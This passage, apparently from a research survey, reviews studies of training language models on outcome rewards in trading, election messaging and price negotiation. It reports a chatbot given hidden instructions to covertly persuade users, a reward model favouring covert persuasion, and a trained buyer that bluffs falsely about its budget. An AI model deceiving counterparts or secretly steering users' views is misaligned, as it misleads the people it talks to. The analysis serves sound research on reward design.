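Developers can get much longer records from back-tests, which run a strategy on historical prices. But a language model may have memorized what happened, as with old lawsuits. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes research in which models recalled exact index levels from before their training data ended and none from afterwards. In another study it covers, the Sharpe ratios of trading agents (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) fell by 51% to 62% when the test period moved past the end of the training data. In one experiment, telling a model to ignore what it knew about later events did not help, but using models trained only on earlier text did.

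*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) finds that most studies of trading agents, including agents trained by reinforcement learning, use short historical periods and don't control for this bias. Testing only on recent dates prevents the agent from relying on memory, but the record is then short again. Trying many strategies on those dates and keeping the best also selects for luck.

### Training on returns

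Training on returns has one big advantage over training on lawsuits. A small trade barely moves the price, so once the day is over, a developer can score any number of alternative portfolios against the same market. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this in *Trade-R1* to train a small Qwen model with GRPO, comparing eight answers to the same Chinese market news. The basic reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. This reward still credited every answer that picked a share that rose by luck.

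Two other rewards in the comparison also scored the reasoning. A second language model checked whether the evidence supported the reasoning, whether the decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the decision fitted the evidence. The average of these checks gave a score $s$ between 0 and 1. One reward added $2s$ to the return $r$. The other multiplied gains by $0.5+s$ and losses by $2-s$, so a 4% gain scored 6 with perfect reasoning and 2 with baseless reasoning, while a 4% loss scored −4 with perfect reasoning and −8 with baseless reasoning.

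Gains and losses are treated differently because simply multiplying $r$ by $s$ let bad reasoning reduce the penalty for a loss. When Sun and colleagues did this, the model's reasoning scores were lower on losing trades (0.58) than on winning ones (0.71).

All versions trained on Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025. The tests covered the following four months in China and the United States:

| Reward | Return, China | Return, US | Sharpe ratio, China | Sharpe ratio, US | Reasoning score, China |
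|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 2.79 | 2.18 | 0.90 |
| Return only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 3.03 | 1.71 | 0.44 |
| Return plus reasoning | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 3.07 | 1.47 | 0.96 |
| Return scaled by reasoning | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 3.04 | 1.95 | 0.97 |
| Market index | 17.9% | 10.4% | 3.31 | 2.42 | – |

Rewarding returns alone clearly damaged the reasoning, and both combined rewards prevented this, which is useful if people have to check the model's advice. The evidence that better reasoning leads to higher returns is weak. In China, the scaled reward earned almost the same as returns alone. In the United States, it earned 2.7 points more, but that difference is well within the variation between training runs, and the untrained model earned more than all three trained versions. The version that added the reasoning score had much better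 reasoning than the returns-only version in both markets, but the lowest American return.

Sun and colleagues argue that the scaled reward reduces noise because lucky trades will come with poor reasoning. But a well-reasoned trade can also be lucky, and the formula then multiplies luck's effect on the reward by 1.5.

The margins in the table show only how much results varied between runs on the same prices. Four months contain about eight separate ten-day periods, so another four months might produce a different ranking. The high Chinese returns may not reflect skill either. The models could choose from nearly all listed companies, so subtracting a large-company index's return would not remove any extra return from holding smaller ones.

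None of the three rewards penalised volatility, and the index had a better Sharpe ratio than every trained version in both markets. Earlier trading systems such as FinRL and DeepTrader used rewards based on risk-adjusted returns, but Sun and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

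## Randomised message tests in elections

An election campaign gets one result for everything it said and did, while an investment fund reports a return every month. The election result also depends on the opponent, the economy and how many voters always back the same party. Suppose these influences give a party's vote share a standard deviation of five points across races, and a better message would add one point. By the rule used earlier for comparing two policies, detecting the improvement would take about 390 races with each message. If the learner saw only who won, it would take about 620, because a landslide and a win by one vote would count the same.

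Even results from many races could mislead a learner unless the messages were assigned at random. For example, if candidates who are behind attack more, attack advertisements will appear to cause losses.

### Testing messages on individual voters

A randomised message test uses individual voters' opinions as the outcome. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Swayable runs such tests for American campaigns. Swayable recruits people online and shows each person either one of the campaign's video ads, chosen at random, or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. Everyone then rates how likely they are to vote for the candidate, and the researchers convert the answers to a 0–100 scale. The ad's effect is the difference between its viewers' average answer and the placebo viewers'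 average. Both groups live in the same economy and have seen the same opponent, so those influences cancel out, just as a judge's leaning does when the same judge compares several drafts of a brief.

The test isolates an ad's effect much better than an election result does, but that effect can differ from the ad's effect in a campaign. People answer immediately after watching, so an ad whose effect fades within days can beat one whose effect lasts. The other side has no chance to reply. Respondents watch the ad as part of the survey, while voters at home can look away. Respondents also report only which candidate they prefer, so the test largely misses whether an ad gets existing supporters to vote.

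### Effects on real voters

Field experiments avoid some of these problems. A campaign contacts a random selection of voters, and researchers later compare them with similar voters it did not contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and found that the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They then ran nine more, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

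"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" found persuasion in only two rare circumstances. The first was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. The second was when a campaign contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it later faded.

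An average of zero doesn't rule out very small effects. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a percentage point in an evenly divided electorate would take about four million voters in each group, unless the researchers knew a lot about the voters beforehand. Hewitt and colleagues say that Kalla and Broockman's 40 experiments included only one published test of candidates' television ads, and they use a separate estimate that television advertising wins one net vote for every $200 spent. At that rate, $1 million would win 5,000 votes, which could decide a close race but would be very hard to trace to a particular ad.

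### How much ads differ

Hewitt and colleagues analysed every test of a candidate ad that Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive contains 146 experiments on 617 ads, with about 500,000 respondents. Because it is complete, campaigns could not hide their failures. The researchers separated the real differences between ads from the differences that chance would produce:

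| Elections | Respondents per ad | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| 2020, below the presidential race | 348 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

On average, the standard deviation of the ads' effects is about half their mean effect, so it is common for an ad to be 50% better or worse than average.

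These differences are still small compared with the noise in a single test. Suppose that respondents' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for party and similar characteristics. The average over 717 people then has a standard error of about 0.75 points, more than twice the true standard deviation between presidential ads. If an ad tests one point above average, the formula used for the Travis County lawyers gives an estimate of only about 0.17 points above average. Reliably telling apart two ads that differ by 0.34 points would take about 54,000 respondents per ad.

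A campaign can benefit from testing without being that certain. If it tests five presidential ads on 717 people each and runs the one with the best score, it can expect to gain about 0.16 points over an average ad. That is a 19% improvement, compared with 46% for a perfect test.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much testing ads would help a Senate campaign, assuming that each ad costs $15,000 to make and each respondent costs $2.50. Given the variability they found, the best strategy was to spend roughly 10–13% of the media budget on testing. For a campaign with $1 million, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 it would have won otherwise, an increase of 32%. The gain was larger for a campaign with $5 million, at 15,197 votes on top of 25,000, or 61%, because it could afford to make and test more ads.

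The simulations assume that if one ad does 50% better than another in a survey, it will also do 50% better on television. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption. They do cite some reassuring evidence from researchers who retested a set of policy ads after six months and found that the ads that had done better the first time tended to do better again. The simulations also leave out the opponent's own ad testing, which would cancel some of the gain.

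Campaigns can't easily replace testing with general rules about what works. Research assistants coded the ads for features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. Only one of 39 comparisons across types of election gave a consistent, statistically significant result. Pushier ads made viewers like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but did not consistently change how they planned to vote. Features that predicted success in the 2018 races did not predict it in similar races in 2020. A reward model trained on the 2018 tests might therefore have predicted poorly which ads would work two years later.

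### Can professionals tell which messages work?

Campaigns also pay consultants for their judgement. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested that judgement on 172 messages about 21 issues, including student debt and border security. The messages were short texts taken from real advocacy, such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). One argued for legalising marijuana by citing a Gallup poll in which 66% of people supported it.

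To measure the messages' effects, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to see messages on three issues or none, then asked for their opinions. This gave 67,215 observations. They then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. Of the professionals, 91% were directly involved in developing messages.

The professionals and the public both did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the professionals were not meaningfully better than the public. Highly experienced professionals and self-described experts on an issue did no better.

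One plausible reason is that professionals rarely get useful feedback. Someone who has worked on twenty campaigns has seen only twenty election results. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* reports that only 53% of the professionals in the study often used rigorous testing.

The measured effects were also noisy. Each message had at most about 390 observations, so even a perfect forecaster would have disagreed with some of the measurements. This noise lowers everyone's apparent accuracy and makes real differences between the groups harder to see.

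Academics and practitioners both made better forecasts than the public in *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive in forecasting interventions*, which compared 14,076 forecasts with the results of an experiment on reducing partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices and political violence. Both groups also outperformed the public in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, which tested seven messages, although all the groups overestimated the effects. Differences between those interventions may have been easier to spot than differences between two ordinary campaign messages.

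The Broockman result gives developers a reason to be cautious about training a policy on consultants' ratings of how well its messages will persuade voters, because those ratings may have little to do with what voters do. If most consultants wrongly believe that testimonials work, the policy will learn to write testimonials, and averaging more of their scores won't correct the error.

The study didn't ask experts to judge whether an argument is sound, so it doesn't show that they are bad at it. An economist may be unable to predict whether a message about student debt will change anyone's mind, but can still check its figures. The measured effects couldn't be used to grade the economist's checking, because a false message could have been the most persuasive of the 172. How well lawyers can rate a brief is also a separate question.

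### Can language models do better?

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a 2026 study in *Nature* led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The researchers had the model answer each survey as various Americans who had seen a given message, then compared the simulated answers between messages, as they would with real respondents. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online before the model's training data ended, so memorisation does not explain the accuracy. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85.

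Bickley, an academic at Queensland University of Technology, says the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. That would mislead a campaign deciding whether an ad is worth its cost, but it matters less for choosing between ads. If every prediction were exactly double the real effect, the ranking would not change, and GRPO would give the same scores because it divides by the spread within each group.

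A high correlation across 70 different experiments may overstate how well a model can choose between two ads for the same candidate, because some of the correlation could come from recognising which topics or types of experiment produce large effects. The correlations were lower on 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

None of this shows that models beat campaign professionals. The *Nature* study compared the model with pooled forecasts, in which individual errors partly cancel, and did not use Broockman and colleagues' 172 messages. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that models predicted effects in the wrong direction for some interventions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports small errors on 3,068 effects from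 papers released after the models' training data ended, but those were effects of economic programmes, not political messages.

Bickley suggests using model forecasts to supplement pilot studies, and notes that model and human forecasts combined were more accurate than either alone. A campaign could have a model narrow fifty drafts to five and then test those on people.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

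*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign ads did in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But people in a survey have agreed to read or discuss whatever the researchers choose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

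Researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do so only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the ordinary chatbot, and a random subset of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

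The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) for the open conversation.

The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to raise basic income, and did so in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and conversation suggestions to every participant's version. Even then, 40% of its users never encountered the topic.

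Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment by that increase, as in the Philadelphia study of public defenders, gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people who had such a conversation because of their assignment. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

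Timing accounts for some of the remaining difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In an earlier test on the same platform, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first, but the effect had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up on basic income after seeing how small the covert effect was, so it is unclear how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

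Learning from a signal this weak would take a very large number of users. If one covert policy were 20% more persuasive than another, detecting the difference would take about 140,000 people using the chatbots for eight weeks, judging by the study's margins of error. Detecting a 20% difference in open conversations would take about 1,600 people and a single survey. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the larger experiment, but it would have to keep asking them about their politics. A developer is more likely to train on survey conversations, and the policy could then become good at persuading people who have agreed to listen without learning how to get people to listen in the first place.

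Training on users' preferences could favour covert persuasion over open persuasion. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led to covert arguments and generated openly persuasive replies to the same messages. A reward model trained to predict what users like scored the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs. Participants noticed even the covert version to some extent. They rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to recommend it.

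The open conversation moved supporters of basic income against the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. A reward for changing people's minds would therefore have reinforced the chatbot's arguments for either side, regardless of which side is right.

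## Training language models to negotiate for a computed payoff

A price negotiation between two language models can be scored without asking anyone who argued better. The developer sets the most the buyer can pay and the least the seller can accept, the two models negotiate, and a short program computes a score from the agreed price. The developer can also repeat the negotiation many times with the same opponent and limits, which isn't possible with a court case. So if outcome rewards work well in any contest, they should work well in this one.

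The opponent still affects the result because it is also the decider. A policy can get a higher payoff by becoming better at bargaining in general or by exploiting the weaknesses of the one model it trains against.

### From a price to a reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with the reward

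$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|},$$

where $B$ is the buyer's budget, $P$ the agreed price and $C$ the seller's cost. In one test, the product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer had a budget of $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The trained buyer got the cologne for $30, so it saved $26 out of a possible $32.76 and earned 0.79. The same model had paid $56 before training, which earns 0. Talks that end without a deal also earn 0, and a buyer that offers more than its budget or breaks the required format gets −1.

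Dividing by the gap between the budget and the seller's cost corrects for the difficulty of the case. If the seller's cost had been $5, a price of $30 would have earned only 0.51, because the seller could have gone much lower. But a real buyer rarely learns the seller's cost. A company that trained a model on its own purchases would know its budgets and the prices it paid, but it could not tell a tough seller from one with high costs.

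GRPO compares eight negotiations over the same product and divides by the spread of their rewards. Dividing all eight rewards by the same gap beforehand therefore has no effect on training, unless one of the negotiations received the fixed penalty of −1. A developer needs the seller's cost mainly to compare results across products, or to learn from negotiations that happen only once, as real ones do.

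For some products the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so the buyer did best by walking away, which earned a reward of 0. The seller could not sell below cost, so any deal would have put the buyer over budget by at least the difference between the two and earned −1. The buyer's average reward on these products began at −0.44 and rose towards zero.

### How the buyer learned to haggle

The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model. Software blocked any reply in which the seller went below its cost, since the buyer could otherwise have earned rewards by confusing the seller into a loss. The buyer could send at most six messages. Liu and colleagues used data on 802 Amazon products for training and 128 others for testing. Training consisted of 60 updates, each using 512 negotiations,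 for a total of about 31,000 negotiations.

The paper describes four phases in the buyer's training. The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 updates it learned to open much lower, because every dollar off the price raised the reward. Between updates 12 and 20, its offers became so low that the seller often walked away, and the average reward stalled. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and more talks ended in a deal. From update 30 onwards it lowered them again, but about 90% of talks still ended in a deal.

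Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by keeping the buyer's offers and replacing its words with neutral ones. The buyer may instead have learned how low this particular seller would go and how quickly to raise its own offers.

They then compared the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, against several sellers:

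| Seller | Reward, trained buyer | Reward, GPT-5.4 | Deals, trained buyer | Deals, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.77 | 0.40 | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 75% | 91% |
| Training model, told to beg | 0.70 | 0.38 | 77% | 89% |
| Training model, told to insult | 0.50 | 0.13 or 0.23 | 73% | 64% |
| Training model, told not to budge | 0.12 | 0.00 or 0.03 | 40% | 7% |

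The paper gives two different rewards for GPT-5.4 against each of the last two sellers, but the trained buyer did better by either figure.

The second row is the best evidence that the buyer learned something general, because it did not train against GPT-5.4. The trained buyer's reward was more than twice that of GPT-5.4 as buyer, but only about half of what it earned from the familiar seller. It also lost more deals. When it reached a deal, it took about 54% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for GPT-5.4. A failed deal costs the seller too, but the reward counts only the buyer's side.

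The hostile sellers are a weaker test than they seem, because all three were the training model with an extra paragraph of instructions. The results show that the buyer can cope with a change of manner, but not whether it can cope with an unfamiliar model.

### What the buyer said

In the published transcript of the cologne negotiation, the trained buyer offers $10 and says it is "really tight on budget". It then offers $25, which it calls fair, and finally $30, saying "I can go no higher". This last statement was false, since the buyer could have paid $56 and had just noted in its private reasoning that the seller's price of $35 was within budget.

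In the same negotiation, the untrained buyer truthfully told the seller that $56 was its maximum, and the seller accepted $56. The untrained buyer's payoff was 0, compared with 0.79 for the trained buyer, which bluffed.

The model may not have invented these lines during training. The buyer's instructions include a sample message from a shopper who is tight on budget and asks to buy an apple for $10. The trained buyer's opening is almost the same, including the price. The untrained buyer had the same instructions but opened at $50, so training may have taught the model to use the sample message.

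Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the trained buyer made false statements, and one pair of transcripts is not enough to tell. But the reward depends only on the price, so a false statement is rewarded as much as a true one that leads to the same price. Many negotiators would regard a false claim about one's own limit as an ordinary bluff, but the same reward would also reinforce making up an offer from a rival seller if that brought the price down.

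### When a gain depends on the opponent

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers instead of buyers, using contracts with seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as price, one side's gain was the other's loss. On others, the two sides preferred different options and cared to different degrees, so both could gain by trading one term for another.

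The seller scored between 0, for its worst possible contract, and 1, for its best. Failing to reach a deal scored -0.3. This scale uses only the seller's own preferences, so a real company could calculate it if it could put a value on every term. But the score doesn't correct for a buyer who happens to want exactly what the seller wants to keep. The penalty also made any deal better than none, so these sellers had no reason to learn when to walk away.

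To make comparisons fair, Tabacof and Joglekar gave every version of the seller the same 1,152 negotiations. They drew 64 random sets of preferences for each of nine settings, such as a job offer or a used-car sale, and used each set with two buyers. Subtracting one version's score from another's on the same negotiation removes the effect of that negotiation's difficulty, even if nobody can measure it. The sellers trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini and were tested against two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

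They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, first with a standard learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, and then with a rate three times as high:

| Parameters | Score before training | Score, standard rate | Gain, standard rate | Score, tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | +0.001 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | +0.023 | 0.518 |
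| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | +0.063 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | +0.078 | 0.623 |

At the standard rate, larger models gain more, and the smallest seems to learn nothing. The last column suggests that its updates were too small. Even so, the best-behaved version of the smallest model scored well below the untrained 12-billion model, so training did not make up for the difference in size. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and another run could have produced somewhat different gains.

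The paired design estimates the gain precisely from few contests. The gain is 0.023, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.035. In the earlier calculation, distinguishing two policies whose win rates differ by two points took about 9,800 contests for each policy. Fewer are enough here because a graded payoff carries more information than a win or a loss, and pairing removes much of the remaining noise.

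Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate. Its average score rose by 0.05, which looks like a modest improvement. They report that it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5, while for the other versions of this model the difference was between 0.032 and 0.079. Combining these differences with the average scores gives the result against each buyer:

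| | Against GPT-5.6-Terra | Against Claude Sonnet 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| After training at ten times the rate | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Change | +0.11 | −0.01 | +0.05 |

The whole gain came from the buyer in the same model family as the training buyers, so the average combines a large gain with no gain. Running more negotiations against the same two buyers would make the average more precise without revealing this difference, and a developer who tested only on GPT models would have reported twice the average gain. With only one buyer from each family, it is unclear whether the seller had learned a weakness of GPT models in general or one that GPT-5.6-Terra happens to share with the training buyers.

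The seller had mostly learned to refuse concessions. Its payoff per deal rose from 0.47 to 0.58, while the share of talks that ended in a deal fell from 94% to 88%. In failed talks it repeated the same refusal until time ran out. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that the training buyers rewarded this stubbornness but Claude Sonnet 5 did not. The seller's writing had also got worse. More than 90% of its messages contained stray fragments of code, and over half began with "I appreciate". Reading a few transcripts would have revealed this, but the average score did not.

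A different concern with the other versions is that the seller gained at the buyer's expense. At the standard rate, the buyer's losses equaled 88% of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter model and 93% for the 31-billion one, so these sellers mainly learned to take a larger share. At the tripled rate, the buyer lost only about half of what the seller gained, and the two sides together ended up slightly better off. Training did not directly reward this joint gain, since the reward ignored the buyer's payoff.

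The sellers had also never trained on used-car sales, where only two of the eight gains at the standard and tripled rates were distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence of failure, because each version had only 128 car negotiations and the margin of error was about as large as the gains.

### More deals or better deals

A negotiator can raise its average payoff by closing more deals or by getting more from each, but the two goals can conflict. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with itself. They then negotiated against GPT-4.1 and learned from a reward.

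When the 14-billion-parameter model acted as a seller against GPT-4.1, imitation raised its share of the gap by at least 15 percentage points but cut its deal rate from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate to 99.0% but lowered the share to 40.2%, almost exactly its level before imitation.

Multiplying the two figures gives what the seller earned per negotiation, counting failed talks as zero. The untrained seller earned 38% of the gap and the fully trained one 40%. After imitation training alone, the seller's share was at most 68% in any price range, so it earned at most 34% of the gap per negotiation, less than the untrained seller, even though its deals were much better.

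Bergemann and colleagues attribute the return to easy deals to the reward. The policy received its share of the gap for a profitable deal and zero for walking away or making a deal at a loss, so refusing a deal never earned more than accepting one. Where no profitable deal was possible, the 8-billion-parameter seller accepted a loss from GPT-4.1 in 4% of talks before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, a held-out opponent, it did so in 6.5% of talks after reinforcement learning. A penalty for such deals would probably help. In the cologne experiment, where the buyer lost a full point for an offer above budget, those offers fell from about 10% of talks to 0.1%.

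This explanation doesn't account for the smaller model's results as a buyer, where reinforcement learning reduced the payoff it was supposed to increase. After imitation, the model closed 69.8% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and took 40.8% of the gap in each, or 28% per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it took 20.4% of the gap in each deal, so it would have earned only 20% per negotiation even if it had closed every possible deal.

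The rest of the reward may be responsible, because up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points were for writing valid commands and making consistent offers. The policy could have earned more of those points while its bargaining got worse. The training may also have worked badly for some other reason. Bergemann and colleagues call the work a pilot study, with one training opponent and two model sizes.

### Scoring one reply at a time

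To avoid giving every message in a negotiation the same credit, a developer can estimate where each possible reply would lead.

One way is to simulate the rest of the conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this during the negotiation, without retraining the model, in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. The model generates several strategies and writes a reply for each. It continues each conversation against a second model that imitates the opponent, then sends the reply with the best simulated result. Suppose a seller with a cost of $20 could hold out for $40 or offer $35. If holding out leads to a deal in four simulations out of ten and the lower offer in eight, holding out earns $8 on average and the lower offer earns $12, so the seller offers $35.

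The simulation is only as accurate as its imitation of the opponent, which relies on transcripts of earlier negotiations with that opponent. When the transcripts don't show how the opponent would react, the imitating model has instructions to guess in the seller's favour. This encourages the seller to try new approaches, and if a guess is wrong, the new transcript records the mistake for use in later negotiations. In a one-off negotiation, the seller can't use that correction, and a wrong guess could lose the deal.

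The Google researchers behind this method also prove that no single policy is best against every opponent. For example, a buyer might accept a high price only after hearing one particular sentence. Any fixed policy almost never says some sentences, so there is always a possible buyer against whom it does badly. Real buyers don't behave this way, but the researchers also compared seven sets of instructions, including "cunning", "desperate" and "fully rational" styles, and none did best against all the others. Showing a model its past negotiations was not enough to make it adapt. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times in a row, their results mostly stayed flat. With opponent simulation, results improved over repeated rounds in both games tested.

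Another way is to reward each reply with a model's prediction of the final payoff. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let a policy hold 400 conversations and recorded how each ended. They then trained a second model to predict the final payoff from the conversation so far and the policy's next reply. They used these predictions as the rewards for single replies in GRPO, and the improved policy held the next 400 conversations. This suits a company whose counterparties are real customers, because nobody has to replay or simulate a conversation during training.

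Learning from records this way avoids the earlier problem of the lawyer who chose between long and short briefs after seeing a look that no transcript recorded. Here the policy sees only the conversation, all of which is logged, so nothing outside the log can affect both the choice of reply and the result. However, the predictions are reliable only for replies similar to those the policy has tried. Jiang and colleagues suggest deliberately varying the policy's tone and message length, although training then has to correct for the difference between the varied policy and the original.

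They tested the method in six simulated negotiations after four rounds of training, and it had the highest score in five of them on new scenarios. The scores below count a payoff for less if it takes longer to reach:

| Negotiation | Before training | Each reply scored without looking ahead | Each reply scored by predicted final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a second-hand item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
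| Division of books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Division of camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Looking ahead made almost no difference when the two sides were only haggling over a price. It seems to have helped more with the books, hats and balls, which the two sides valued differently. In that task, the policy learned to reveal its own values less often, use what the other side revealed, and trade items it valued less for ones it valued more. With the camping supplies, a simpler method that learned only from whether the two sides reached agreement did best, with 0.54.

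Jiang and colleagues used new scenarios for these tests but kept the same opponent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The policy could therefore have learned habits that work only against its training opponent, as Tabacof and Joglekar's stubborn seller did.

### Negotiator, partner and pairing

A tournament in which every model faces every other can show how much of a result comes from each side. Before their training experiments, Bergemann and colleagues had five models negotiate as both buyer and seller with every model, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings covered the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In deals where both sides could gain, the buyer's share of the gap ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from OpenAI's o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3.

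A simple sum predicts these results well. Buyers took 37.1% of the gap on average. As a buyer, o3 took 10.1 points more than that, and buyers facing DeepSeek-V3 took 13.3 points more. Adding these up predicts that o3 should take 60.5% when it buys from DeepSeek-V3, close to the actual 61.8%. The same calculation works for the other pairings with published figures in the main text:

| Buyer | Seller | Predicted buyer's share | Actual buyer's share |
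|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 48.4% | 48.5% |
| o3 | o3 | 33.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | o3 | 10.2% | 11.6% |

The choice of seller accounts for about three-fifths of the variation that these sums predict across all 25 pairings, and the choice of buyer accounts for the rest. In the four pairings shown, the particular combination of models adds or subtracts less than 1.5 points. These results are averages over hundreds of products, so single negotiations would vary more.

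The table also shows that raw results can be misleading when buyers face different opponents. The strongest buyer in the tournament, o3, took only 32.3% against itself, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3 took 48.5% against itself. A learner given only those two numbers would copy DeepSeek-V3.

Small pairing effects would support rating each negotiator with a single score, as the contest formula does. But nobody had trained these five models against a particular opponent, and their instructions all gave the same strategy advice. Training can create a pairing effect, as shown by the seller that improved against GPT-5.6-Terra but not against Claude Sonnet 5.

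Dividing credit for results between people in the same way requires each person to bargain with several partners, preferably assigned at random. Ordinary records don't provide this. Bergemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Backus and co-authors of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay, in which patient buyers paid less and experienced traders captured more of the gap between buyer and seller. But eBay traders choose what to bargain over and with whom, so experienced traders may do better partly because they choose easier deals. Bergemann and colleagues also cite software that Green and Plunkett trained on eBay records, which did better than human buyers by opening lower and bargaining for longer.

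*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a much larger tournament in which people also supplied the strategies. Entrants wrote and refined instructions for language models, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Warmth, dominance and planning were all important to how well the models did. None of the rewards in this section directly measures warmth, but a policy could still learn it if friendly messages led to better deals.

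All the training experiments above involved one buyer and one seller, but real sellers usually have competitors. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports two failures that occurred when sellers competed for scarce customers and that a one-to-one test would not have revealed. A policy trained only in isolated negotiations reached far fewer deals once rivals could take its customers. Training the same kind of policy against rivals prevented that collapse, but the new version failed because the numbers it received as input in the tournament did not match those it had seen in training.

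## Training language models to win over voters, customers and judges

A short program can score a negotiation from the agreed price, but a sales pitch, campaign speech or legal argument succeeds only if an audience or judge prefers it. The reward then depends on what that audience or judge likes and what they fail to notice. A single campaign message moves real voters very little, but a training algorithm can compare thousands of messages and reinforce even a slight advantage, whether it comes from a better argument or from a false claim that nobody checked.

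### Pitches, speeches and posts

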